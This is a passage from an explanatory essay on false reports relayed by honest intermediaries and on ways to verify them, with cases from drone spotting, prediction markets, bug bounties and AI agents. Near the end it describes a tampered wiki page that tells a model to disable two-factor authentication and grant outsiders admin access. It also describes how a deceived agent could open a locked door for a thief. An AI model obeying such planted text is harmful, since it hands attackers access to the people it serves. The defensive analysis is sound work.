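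### ePPO and decoy drones

Ukrainians report missiles, drones and aircraft through another app, ePPO. A user who sees or hears something in the sky selects the type of target and presses a button, and the phone adds its own location. Users must log in through Diia, the military intelligence directorate said at the app's launch (Mezha.Media, 2022). According to *Citizen Sensors* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), users had sent more than four million reports by December 2025, and the app now has over 850,000 verified users.

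The software combines reports to estimate a target's direction and speed. For example, if one person hears a drone over a village and another hears it four minutes later over a village 12 km to the west, it is probably flying west at about 180 km/h. In Media Center Ukraine's *The ePPO app (electronic air defense forces app) will now notify users*, the app's developer says that AI works out a target's probable route and where it will be in ten minutes. Air defence crews use the prediction, and the app warns people along the route.

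In *The “ePPO” application helps to close the Ukrainian sky by 80%*, Perepechko cites Ukraine's deputy defence minister as saying that a report appears on officers' maps within two to seven seconds. That leaves no time for a person to check it first. Officers see the marks alongside radar data and decide what to do, but they rely on citizens most when radar shows nothing. Ukrinform's *Ingenious mobile app helps down first Russian missile in Ukraine* describes the app's first success, in October 2022. Several people reported a cruise missile flying too low for radar, and a crew shot it down with a shoulder-fired weapon.

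Small Wars Journal says false reports could lead crews to fire expensive interceptors at cheap targets, or to use scarce defences against attacks that don't exist. It treats this as a risk and gives no example of it happening to ePPO. To make an imaginary drone seem to cross the country, an adversary would need several verified accounts that appeared to be in the right places at the right times. A single false report would probably look like an error.

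Russia can create a convincing track more easily by flying a real object. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) describes the Gerbera, which resembles the Geran-2 attack drone but is made of cheap materials and often serves as a decoy. The study concludes that such tactics force Ukraine to use up costly air defences. An honest, verified spotter in the right place can still mistake a Gerbera for an attack drone. Twenty others along its route may make the same mistake, and their reports will agree on its speed and direction because a real object is flying there. But the reports do not corroborate one another about the type of drone, because all the spotters are relying on an appearance that Russia designed.

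The decoys are well documented, but they target the whole air defence system. It is unclear how often they have fooled ePPO users, or how often crews have fired at a decoy because of a citizen's report.

A crew that fires at a decoy may also have made the right decision. Suppose the wasted interceptor costs a twentieth as much as the damage from letting a real attack drone through. Under the rule for acting on uncertain reports, the crew should fire whenever the drone has more than about a 5% chance of being real. If Russia sent nine decoys for every armed drone, it would still be worth firing at all ten, and the crew would run out of interceptors even though each decision was correct.

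### The hacked Associated Press account

Air defence has to act within minutes, before a missile arrives. Trading programs act even faster because they compete to trade first. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones share index fell by about 1% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House said the report was false. Many observers blamed programs that scan news for important words and trade on them automatically, although human traders also saw the tweet.

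The account takeover was impersonation, since nobody at the agency chose to publish the story. Twitter introduced two-factor authentication the following month, which made such takeovers harder but would not stop a deceived reporter from posting the same false story.

Checking for corroboration might have prevented the losses in either case. Other news organisations have reporters at the White House who would soon have reported an explosion there. But a trader who waits even a minute for a second report will get a much worse price if the first one is true. The same trade-off applies to any automated system that profits from being first.

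### Bettors who want a report changed

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, give strangers a financial reason to influence a report. On Polymarket, one of the largest, written rules define each outcome. A proposed result becomes final automatically unless someone disputes it, in which case holders of a cryptocurrency token can vote on it. Many bets depend on what journalists and researchers publish, although the process doesn't require an AI to judge the evidence.

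*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me* (Fabian, 2026) gives the clearest account of an attempt to change a report. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh on 10 March 2026. People had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the rules, an intercepted missile didn't count, even if parts of it landed in Israel, so those who had bet against a strike needed the missile to have been intercepted.

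They first tried to deceive Fabian. A man calling himself Aviv emailed him that the municipality and the ambulance service had corrected their reports, and that only a fragment of an interceptor had fallen. Fabian replied that footage showed a warhead exploding. Someone else then circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree that the missile had been intercepted and promised to fix the article. Other users on X asked him whether it was true.

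The bettors also used an intermediary. A journalist from another outlet told Fabian that an acquaintance had asked him to request the change, which would be "negligible" for Fabian. The journalist didn't know why the acquaintance cared. Fabian told him about the bets, and when the journalist confronted the acquaintance, the man admitted placing some of them. He then offered the journalist a share of his winnings if he could persuade Fabian, and accepting would have made the journalist complicit.

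The approach through a colleague failed partly because the colleague, a journalist, said where the request came from. If he had written only that the article seemed to be wrong, Fabian would have received a correction from a professional he knew, with no obvious reason to connect it to Polymarket. Fabian was also already suspicious by then, because several strangers had asked about the same minor detail. A more patient bettor might have avoided raising that suspicion by using only the colleague.

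The bettors then turned to threats, and one claimed that the report would cost his side $900,000. Fabian told a reporter that he had at least considered changing the article, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He left it unchanged and went to the police, so the attempt to use an honest intermediary failed. Polymarket condemned the harassment and said it had banned the accounts involved.

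Changing a source directly can be simpler. In November 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, said that someone had made an unauthorised edit to its online map of the front line in Ukraine. The edit showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad shortly before Polymarket was due to settle a bet on the town's capture that relied on the map. The institute soon removed the edit. The timing looks suspicious but doesn't prove a motive. Whatever the reason, the edit required access to the map and did not depend on deceiving an honest researcher.

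### Flooding a system with reports

An adversary may also want to stop anyone from finding the true reports, and people sometimes do this unintentionally. The maintainers of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, paid for reports of security flaws through a service called HackerOne. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, describe how reports written by language models began to overwhelm the maintainers. By mid-2025, about 20% of submissions were what the maintainers called AI slop, and only about 5% described a real flaw. In January 2026, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the payments would end, to remove the incentive for poor reports.

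If 20% of reports were slop and 5% were valid, the other 75% were wrong for reasons the maintainers did not attribute to AI, so AI was only part of the problem. These figures are from 2025, and models have since become much better at finding real flaws, so the proportions may have changed. A large number of correct reports would still take a long time to review.

Some of the people who sent false reports to curl were probably honest. Someone who asks a language model to find a flaw and gets a confident description they can't check may well believe it. They then become an intermediary for a false report with no adversary behind it. Ding and colleagues explain that reviewers used to treat clear, well-organised writing as a sign of careful work, and that language models have made this sign much less useful. Reviewers now have to reconstruct a report's reasoning before they can reject it. A model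 can also present a flaw that developers quietly fixed years ago as new, and there may be no public record to contradict it.

Other people flood reporting systems on purpose. In December 2021 Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds or thousands of complaints against critics of the government to get their accounts taken down. Some members also set up fake accounts in a critic's name and then reported the real account as an impostor. These people knew they were misusing the system, but an organiser could generate as many complaints by convincing thousands of followers that a critic had done something terrible. Software that counts complaints would respond the same way.

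Flooding a team with false reports delays its review of the true ones. If a team can review 100 reports a week and normally receives 80, an adversary who adds 20 false ones a week only uses up its spare time. If he adds 120, the team falls behind by 100 reports every week, and after a month a new report waits about four weeks to be read. Information about a software flaw might still be useful by then, but the position of a convoy would not.

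The team could try to keep up by spending half as long on each report, but it would make more mistakes. Even without haste or tiredness, it would have reason to reject more true reports, because only 4% of reports are true during the flood, down from 10%. If a report's details have a likelihood ratio of 10, Bayes' rule gives it a 53% chance of being true in a normal week but only 29% during the flood. A reviewer who acts on anything that is more likely true than false would now reject it, and so would well-calibrated software. This assumes that the false reports look like ordinary ones. If they share a phrase or come from the same few accounts, the team can set them aside together.

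A program could write 10,000 fake tips for very little money. At ICE's figure of 30 minutes each, analysts would need 5,000 hours to handle them, which would cost about $426,000 at the hourly rate in the agency's filing. ICE expects nearly 10,000 tips a week, so it could probably absorb one such attack, but not one every few days.

People have tried to flood ICE using much simpler methods. The Daily Dot reported that social media users urged each other in early 2025 to overwhelm the agency's phone line and web form. A satirical account claimed that ICE had paused the line because most callers were reporting Elon Musk. PolitiFact found no evidence for this, but when its staff called on 31 January, a recorded message said that call volume was unusually high and asked people to submit tips online.

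That advice could make tips harder to judge. Analysts interview callers without a fixed script, so they can ask how a caller knows about the bakery and whether she has ever met the owner. A web tip contains only what the tipster thought to write, and since May 2025 analysts have seen the model's summary of it first.

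## Checking reports without shutting out true ones

The building's owner can check the ticket when the manager files it, when the agent assesses it, when the agent decides whether to unlock the door, and afterwards if the report turns out to be false. Each check takes time and will sometimes turn away a crew that is really coming.

### At intake: who is speaking and how they know

Most systems already authenticate the person making a report. A login and a digital signature stop impostors and tampering, but they don't show whether a crew is coming. Authentication can even help the caller if the owner sets the agent to give more weight to strongly authenticated reports. Requiring authentication also excludes people who can't safely prove who they are.

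The form could also include a question about how the reporter knows. An honest manager has no reason to hide the phone call, so she would probably mention it. But if the choices include "the contractor told me", she will probably pick it, because she thinks it is true. She is less likely to get it wrong if the question is whether she contacted the firm or someone contacted her, and on what number. The question takes a few seconds to answer, but people who file many tickets may start clicking the first option without reading the question. It also works less well for bank customers, since a fraudster can tell them what to answer.

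The system should then keep her original words and the first source next to any summary. The web standards body W3C published a standard format for such provenance records, PROV, in 2013. It describes entities (such as a document), the activities that produced them, and the people, organisations or programs responsible. In PROV, the summary would link to the ticket, and the ticket to the manager and to a phone call from an unidentified man. An agent reading the summary could follow the links back to the call. If three tickets led to the same call, the agent could count them as one piece of evidence.

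Provenance records are useful only if people enter enough detail. If three employees each write "the lift firm" and nobody notes the man's phone number, the software can't link their reports to the same man. The records can also endanger sources. A list of who reported Russian troops from occupied territory would be very useful to Russia. One compromise is to label the report with the type of source, such as "eyewitness" or "heard from a relative", and store the name separately where few people can open it.

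### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services record doubts about a report using the Admiralty code, which is used across NATO. It gives each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
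| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Grading the source separately from the report lets an analyst record that a good source has passed on something dubious, or that a known liar has said something plausible. Separate grades might have prevented the confusion over what "credible" meant in Curveball's case.

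In practice, people find it hard to assign the two grades independently. In a 1968 US Army study, Baker, McKendry and Mace found that officers mostly gave matching pairs, such as B2. *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, in which 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts saw combinations of the two grades and judged how likely the information was to be accurate. The further apart the grades were, the less the analysts agreed with one another, and the less consistent they were when they judged the same combination again. The code therefore works worst when a reliable person relays a doubtful claim, which is the case that matters most here.

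The analysts also treated "cannot be judged" as better than "doubtful" or "not usually reliable". That is reasonable for an ordinary stranger, but an adversary using a new name gets the same middling grade.

The code can't grade each source in a chain separately. The manager might deserve a B and the caller an F, but the report gets only one letter. British police use a different code that partly solves this. It has separate grades for information that the source knows directly, knows indirectly, or knows indirectly with corroboration. The lift ticket would be graded as indirect, uncorroborated knowledge from a reliable source, so the agent would know to look for support elsewhere.

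Grading takes little effort if the reporter's answers on the form determine most of the grade. But a grade of 1 requires confirmation by other sources, and the code has no test of whether those sources are independent. Brutus's reports would have helped Pujol's reports get that grade.

### Checking through a channel the caller doesn't control

Corroboration has to address the doubtful part of the claim. The agent can confirm that the firm holds the lift contract and that the lift has been noisy, but the caller knew both facts before he phoned. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller had told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found someone matching the description, searched him and found a gun. The court ruled the search unlawful because the matching description showed only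 that the caller could identify the man, and gave no reason to think the caller knew about the gun.

In the lift crew's case, the doubt is about whether the firm has booked a job. The agent or a receptionist could find out by calling the number in the maintenance contract.

In the earlier example, the ticket left a 13% chance that the crew was real. Suppose a call-back to the firm's office confirms a real job 95% of the time and a false one 0.5% of the time. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 190 and raises the probability that the crew is real to about 97%, which is above the 95% threshold for unlocking the door. If the firm can't confirm the job, the probability drops below 1%.

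The number has to come from a record that predates the request, because a number in the caller's email would lead back to the caller. For the same reason, the owner should treat a change of contact details as a sensitive request and confirm it through the old details. Otherwise the caller could phone in March to say the lift firm has a new office number, then ask for access to the loading bay in April.

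Checking a report through a second channel can fail if the adversary controls that channel too, as happened in a fraud against the engineering company Arup in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, and suspected fraud. The employee then joined a video call with what looked like the officer and several colleagues, all of them AI-generated fakes, and sent about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million).

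Calling back to check a report takes a few minutes and works only if someone answers. It also favours established suppliers, because a new contractor or a tenant's cousin has no number on file.

### Harder evidence for acts that are hard to undo

Because the action threshold depends on the harm at stake, the agent doesn't need this much evidence for every ticket. Many owners would find it easier to write a list of actions that always require a second source, such as unlocking an outside door at night, adding a keyholder or changing bank details. A list can't cover everything, and an adversary who learns it will look for a combination of unlisted actions that achieves the same result. But the list doesn't depend on the agent noticing that something is wrong.

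The agent could also change its action by keeping the loading bay locked and having a guard open it when the crew shows identification. A legitimate crew would lose a few minutes, but a thief relying on a false ticket would have to deceive a second person face to face.

A delay prevents a loss only if someone learns something in the meantime. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before while they investigate. A coached victim may still be under the fraudster's influence after three days, but by then she might have mentioned the payment to her sister, or the bank might have received a complaint about the same account. Delays also hurt honest customers, such as a buyer who needs to complete a house purchase that afternoon. In the lift case, the manager files her ticket hours before the crew is due, so the owner has time to check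 without delaying anyone.

### When a human reviewer only repeats the machine's view

Many organisations respond to such risks by adding a human reviewer, but this may help little. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still dropped from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

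Reviewers also miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Planted tickets are probably much rarer than that. A reviewer who checks 200 requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is false, will see a false one about once a week. She could approve everything without reading it and still be right 99.9% of the time.

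Both problems have partial remedies. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when the software made them think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the suggestion. People liked these designs least, so an employer may be tempted to remove them. An owner could also mix harmless test tickets into the queue so that false ones are less rare, much as airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

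These remedies make the reviewer pay more attention to the lift ticket, but it contains no mistake for her to find. Unless she calls the firm or talks to the manager, her approval adds little evidence beyond the manager's report.

### Withdrawing a report and what people built on it

Suppose the owner learns the next morning that there was no lift crew. By then, the agent may have saved a note that the lift firm works evenings, stored the caller's number as the firm's, and counted the ticket as another sign that the manager is reliable. Unless someone corrects all of these as well as the ticket, the next false ticket will be easier to plant.

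*A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a program that handles this by storing the reasons for each of its beliefs. When the program drops a belief, it re-examines everything that depended on it and keeps any conclusion that has another good reason. In the building, the note about evening work would be removed because only the caller supported it, but the note that a lift is noisy would stay because tenants had complained about it separately.

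An agent that keeps notes as ordinary text usually has no such links. A sentence in its memory may combine the false ticket with four true ones, and nobody can remove the caller's contribution without rewriting the sentence. The provenance record from intake makes withdrawal possible if the software extends the links to every summary and note. If the owner has already used the ticket to train a new model, deleting the ticket won't undo its effect on that model, and he may have to retrain the model without it.

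Withdrawing a false report works poorly when it depends on readers noticing, as in scientific publishing. Schneider and colleagues (2020) studied citations of a clinical trial report that a medical journal had retracted in 2008 because the data were false. Of the 112 later citing papers they examined, 107 didn't mention the retraction. Many of those papers' authors had probably found the trial through a copy or another paper that carried no warning.

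A withdrawal is itself a report, so an adversary can fake one. If a guard correctly reports a stranger in the loading bay, the adversary could ring the manager, claim the stranger was an apprentice and ask her to cancel the alert. The agent should therefore check withdrawals too. During the check, it can stop relying on the disputed report but keep it on file, then restore it if the withdrawal was false.

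### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance on how their models should treat claims the models can't verify. OpenAI's guidance is in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Anthropic's is in its constitution, and it published the current version in January 2026.

According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new Model Spec directs a model to state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. One example is an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks before paying if the bank details have changed. This is a good rule for handling false reports because the change alone makes the agent stop, so it doesn't have to judge whether the invoice looks suspicious. But the agent asks its own user, who will say yes if a fraudster has already told her that the supplier changed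 banks. The rule would protect her better if the agent also checked with the supplier, using the contact details it had before the change.

The revised document also tells models to distinguish what a user said from what the models inferred. An agent that did this reliably would record "the manager says a crew is coming" rather than "a crew is coming", but neither version would mention the caller.

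The previous version dealt more directly with honest users who pass on harmful material. OpenAI (2025) warned that a user might paste text she hasn't read carefully, or send the model to a web page that an adversary has altered. In its example, a user asks the model to follow security instructions on her company's internal wiki, but the page now contains directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The model should point this out and ask whether she wants it done. This would probably work because the user can see that something is wrong with the page, whereas the facilities manager would find no problem in her ticket.

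Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The wiki example is from the older version but has the same weakness, since few people would find it hard to decide whether to give strangers administrative access. A harder example would be a routine request from a trusted employee that includes one unverified fact.

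Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to a level that users can explicitly override. He consulted an AI model and reports its assessment that the move made no practical difference, because users could already authorise such effects. The move could still matter when the user has been deceived. The caller might tell the manager that the firm is in a hurry and to write "no need to check, I have confirmed this" in her ticket. An owner who wants a call-back every time should enforce it in ordinary software, where the manager can't waive it.

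Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) instructs Claude to imagine everyone who could plausibly be sending a message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Claude may therefore have to refuse a very dangerous task even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help, but it can help with a harmless task even if most senders have bad motives. This resembles deciding whether to unlock the door by weighing the harms across many similar tickets. To cover deceived intermediaries, though, Claude would also have to imagine what might have led an honest manager to write the ticket.

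The constitution comes closer to this chain where it covers AI agents working together. If another agent relays an approval that it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved. Claude should check important approvals against other information, especially before an action it can't undo, and be wary of appeals to urgency or special authority. The same rule would work well for people. The manager has the authority to request access, but not to confirm on the lift firm's behalf that a crew is coming, so her ticket is only a report on that point.

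#### Who bears responsibility when the claim is false

In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a shopkeeper asks how shoplifters operate so that he can stop them. A thief could pretend to be a shopkeeper and get the same answer. OpenAI calls this "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and says it may act against the user's account. That puts the blame on a user who lies, but the manager believes what she reported. Closing her account would punish the wrong person and leave the caller free to try someone else.

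Anthropic lists Claude's degree of responsibility as one factor to weigh. Claude should hold actions nobody asked for to a higher standard than actions it was told to take, and harm it causes directly to a higher standard than harm that occurs through someone else's free choice. On both counts, Claude would bear less blame for the theft, since the manager asked for the door to be open and the thief chose to steal. This is a sensible way to judge an agent with limited information, but it doesn't help the owner decide who should pay for the stolen goods.

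A practical answer is to place the loss on whoever could have prevented it most easily. The UK's refund rules for authorised fraud do something like this. They generally split the loss between the sending and receiving banks, even though the customer authorised the payment, which gives both banks a reason to check. In the building example, the owner decided that a single ticket could open an outside door at night, and only he can require a call-back. He therefore seems a better choice to bear the loss than the manager, unless she ignored a procedure he had given her.

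Models also don't always follow written rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec of the time in 72% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. Those tests covered the whole document, so compliance with its rules on unverified claims could be higher or lower, and newer models may do better.

### What too much checking costs

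Heavy checking does the most damage in emergencies. If someone reports smoke in the loading bay, an agent that waits for a second source could let the fire spread. But if the agent drops every check in an emergency, a thief can avoid them by claiming that someone is trapped in the lift. The owner can reduce this conflict by choosing responses that help a real victim without giving a thief what he wants. The agent could call the fire brigade and send a guard to the bay at once, while someone else phones the lift firm. A false alarm would waste their time, but the guard, and perhaps the fire brigade, would be at the bay when the thief arrived.

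The choice is harder when the helpful action is also the dangerous one. An air defence crew either fires an interceptor or doesn't, and a trading program can't easily reverse a sale at the old price. The system's owner then has to choose between accepting more false reports and rejecting more true ones.

A tip line that requires a verified name will get fewer pranks, but it will also lose witnesses who need anonymity, such as employees who fear for their jobs and residents who fear the police. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported in *Occupational Fraud 2024* that tips uncovered 43% of the workplace frauds it studied, more than three times as many as any other method. That figure includes tips from people who gave their names, so it doesn't show how many cases a ban on anonymity would lose.

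An organisation can question an anonymous source without learning who she is. SecureDrop, which many newspapers use to receive documents, gives each source a random codename that she can use to return later and answer a reporter's questions. A tip line with the same feature would offer some of the benefits of a phone interview, although it wouldn't expose a skilled liar and some sources would never come back.

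Checks also burden some honest people more than others. A large contractor has office staff to answer the phone, while a self-employed locksmith may be working and miss the call. A rule that rejects every unconfirmed visit will turn the locksmith away more often, even if he is just as honest.

Adversaries can benefit directly from distrust. In 1964 Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, defected to the United States. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him, and some CIA officers decided that Nosenko was one of them. The CIA held Nosenko for more than three years, much of the time in solitary confinement, before concluding that he was genuine. A few former officers continued to disagree. If the CIA's final view is right, its fear of KGB deception was enough to deprive it of years of cooperation from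 a real source.

An adversary could do the same to the manager on purpose. He might trick her into filing two trivial false reports, let the owner discover them, and wait for the agent to start discounting her tickets. Her next report, that strangers are loading a van at midnight, might then sit in a queue. This is easy to do if the agent automatically lowers its trust after each false report. A provenance record offers some protection, because the owner can lower his trust in unidentified callers while still believing what the manager sees for herself.

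Basta and colleagues found that prompting a model to be more suspicious has a similar drawback. Call-backs and guards are slower, but they bring in new evidence, so they can reduce both the false reports a system accepts and the true ones it rejects.

### Which step would have caught the lift ticket

The table shows what each check would have done on the evening in the example.

| Check | What happens to the ticket | Does it stop the caller? |
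|---|---|---|
| Login and second factor | The manager logs in correctly | No |
| Question about how she knows | She answers that a man phoned her | Only if her answer triggers a call-back |
| Original words kept with the summary | The agent still sees that the source was a phone call | Only if the agent acts on it |
| Separate grades | Reliable source, indirect knowledge | Only if the grade triggers a call-back |
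| Tickets from colleagues he also phoned | They agree with hers | No, and they may help him |
| Call to the number in the contract | The firm has no job booked | Yes |
| Reviewer who sees only the ticket | She reads a plausible request | Probably not |
| Guard who meets the crew | He checks identification and the job number | Probably |
| Withdrawal the next day | The owner corrects the agent's notes | Too late for this theft |

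Calling the lift firm is the first step that would clearly have exposed the false ticket. The intake questions matter mainly because the agent uses the answers to decide when to call. If the owner requires a call for every night-time request, he doesn't need the questions.

Most of the cost of that policy would come from turning away genuine crews when the firm can't confirm their visits. Suppose the building has 200 genuine night-time visits a year and each call takes five minutes of a receptionist's time. At £20 an hour, the calls would cost about £330 a year. But if the firm's office failed to confirm 5% of genuine visits, the agent would turn away ten crews a year, which at £2,000 per crew would cost £20,000. At £38,000 per theft, the policy would have to prevent about one theft every two years to break even.

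If a guard meets those ten crews instead, at perhaps £50 a visit, the whole policy costs about £830 a year. It would pay for itself by preventing one theft every 45 years. Most of the saving comes from doing a second, slower check instead of refusing the crews.

The caller could get around the call-back by first phoning the lift firm, pretending to be the facilities manager, and booking a real visit for nine o'clock. The firm would then truthfully confirm the job, a real crew would arrive, and the loading bay would be open when he walked in behind them. To stop him, the guard would have to stay at the door after the crew had gone inside.
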